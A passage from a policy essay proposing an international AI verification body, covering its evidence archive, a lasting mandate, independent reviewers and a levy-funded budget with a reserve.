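| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The arrangement costs almost nothing beyond storage. But a bloc of allies could refuse to open the archive when the evidence implicated one of them, or open it to steal secrets. Seven holders would be better than five, because either abuse would then require four governments.

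If the body also sent every member the hashes of its records, the number and timing of the hashes might reveal how busy a data centre is, so the body would have to send them in batches of a fixed size.

### A mandate that lasts

The body's authority should continue until two-thirds of all members vote to end it. Russia ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2017 by vetoing its renewal. The UN's AI panel faces a similar risk. Its members' terms run until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), but the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel at a review in 2027.

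Governments may well object to giving a permanent mandate to a body whose subject changes every few months. They could make the power to inspect permanent and set the technical thresholds separately, since those would need frequent changes. Both treaty drafts let the head change certain thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the two-country version, one government could therefore undo an urgent change by not approving it.

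It would be safer to keep the change in force unless a majority of a larger council rejected it. The head would then have considerable power over an industry, and a decision would be worth billions of dollars to some companies. This is another reason for the strict rules on the head's appointment and later jobs.

No rule can keep a state in the treaty, and if the United States or China left, the body would lose a large part of what it was meant to monitor. A one-year notice period, with monitoring continuing throughout, would at least give the other states time to respond.

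### Reviewers from outside

Two kinds of outside review would address the problems raised in the disputes over the IAEA's state-level approach and the OPCW's report on Douma. A scientific panel would examine each test method before the body first used it, and again every year. If an inspector signed a dissent, outside reviewers would examine that case.

An AI verification body would need independent reviewers, but most people who can judge an AI test work for developers, hope to, or depend on them for access. The UN panel's first report shows how hard this dependence is to avoid. According to Tucker and colleagues, the panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, yet relied heavily on developers' own evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The verification body should publish its reviewers' interests and bar them from cases involving any company that has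 paid them in the past three years. It could draw on statisticians, security engineers and experimental psychologists, who know a good deal about testing and usually have no ties to developers.

If the body publishes a test method, companies also learn how to pass the test. The body could let reviewers see current tests under secrecy rules and publish each test after retiring it. At the pace tests are now retired, most would become public within a year or two.

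### A levy on investment

A levy of 0.05 per cent on the $725 billion that the four largest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise $362.5 million a year. That is about four times the OPCW's budget and would easily pay for everything proposed above, and no legislature would have to approve the money each year.

But the levy would make the body depend on companies instead of states for its money. If the four companies paid equal amounts, each would supply 25 per cent, a larger share than the United States pays at the OPCW. A company that disliked a finding could withhold about $91 million. The body would also still be exposed to pressure from the United States, because all four companies are subject to American law. Washington could cut off the body's whole income by telling them to stop paying, whereas at the OPCW it can withhold only about a fifth.

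A reserve limits both dangers if the body spends much less than it collects. If members capped its spending at $240 million a year, it would save $122.5 million annually and have $245 million after two years, enough for a full year's work.

| What happens next | Yearly income | Yearly shortfall | How long the reserve lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four pay | $362.5 million | None | Not needed |
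| One company stops | $272 million | None | Not needed |
| Two stop, or investment halves | $181 million | $59 million | About four years |
| All four stop | Nothing | $240 million | About one year |

One angry company could then not harm the body, and two could do little before a court or the governing organs had dealt with them. The reserve would help much less against a government, because it would last about a year and the United States has already stayed in arrears to the OPCW for most of a year.

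Members could reduce dependence on Washington by making home states liable for what their companies failed to pay. The money would then stop only if both a company and its government refused to pay. Members should also extend the levy to data centres in every member state, so that Chinese companies paid too.

The levy also gives the body a bad incentive. Its income would rise with investment in AI, so a finding that slowed the industry would cut the body's budget. If a treaty stopped the largest training runs, much of that investment might disappear just when inspectors had the most to check. A fee on installed chips would be steadier, because inspectors have to watch existing chips whether or not anyone buys more. Companies could not avoid the fee by renting computing power, since the owner of the chips would pay it.

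Members would still adopt the budget of a body with its own income and savings, and the rules could allow it to use the reserve only when income fell short. These limits address the complaint, which some members will make, that such a body is unaccountable. The money should be held in at least two countries and two currencies, because a single host government could otherwise freeze it.
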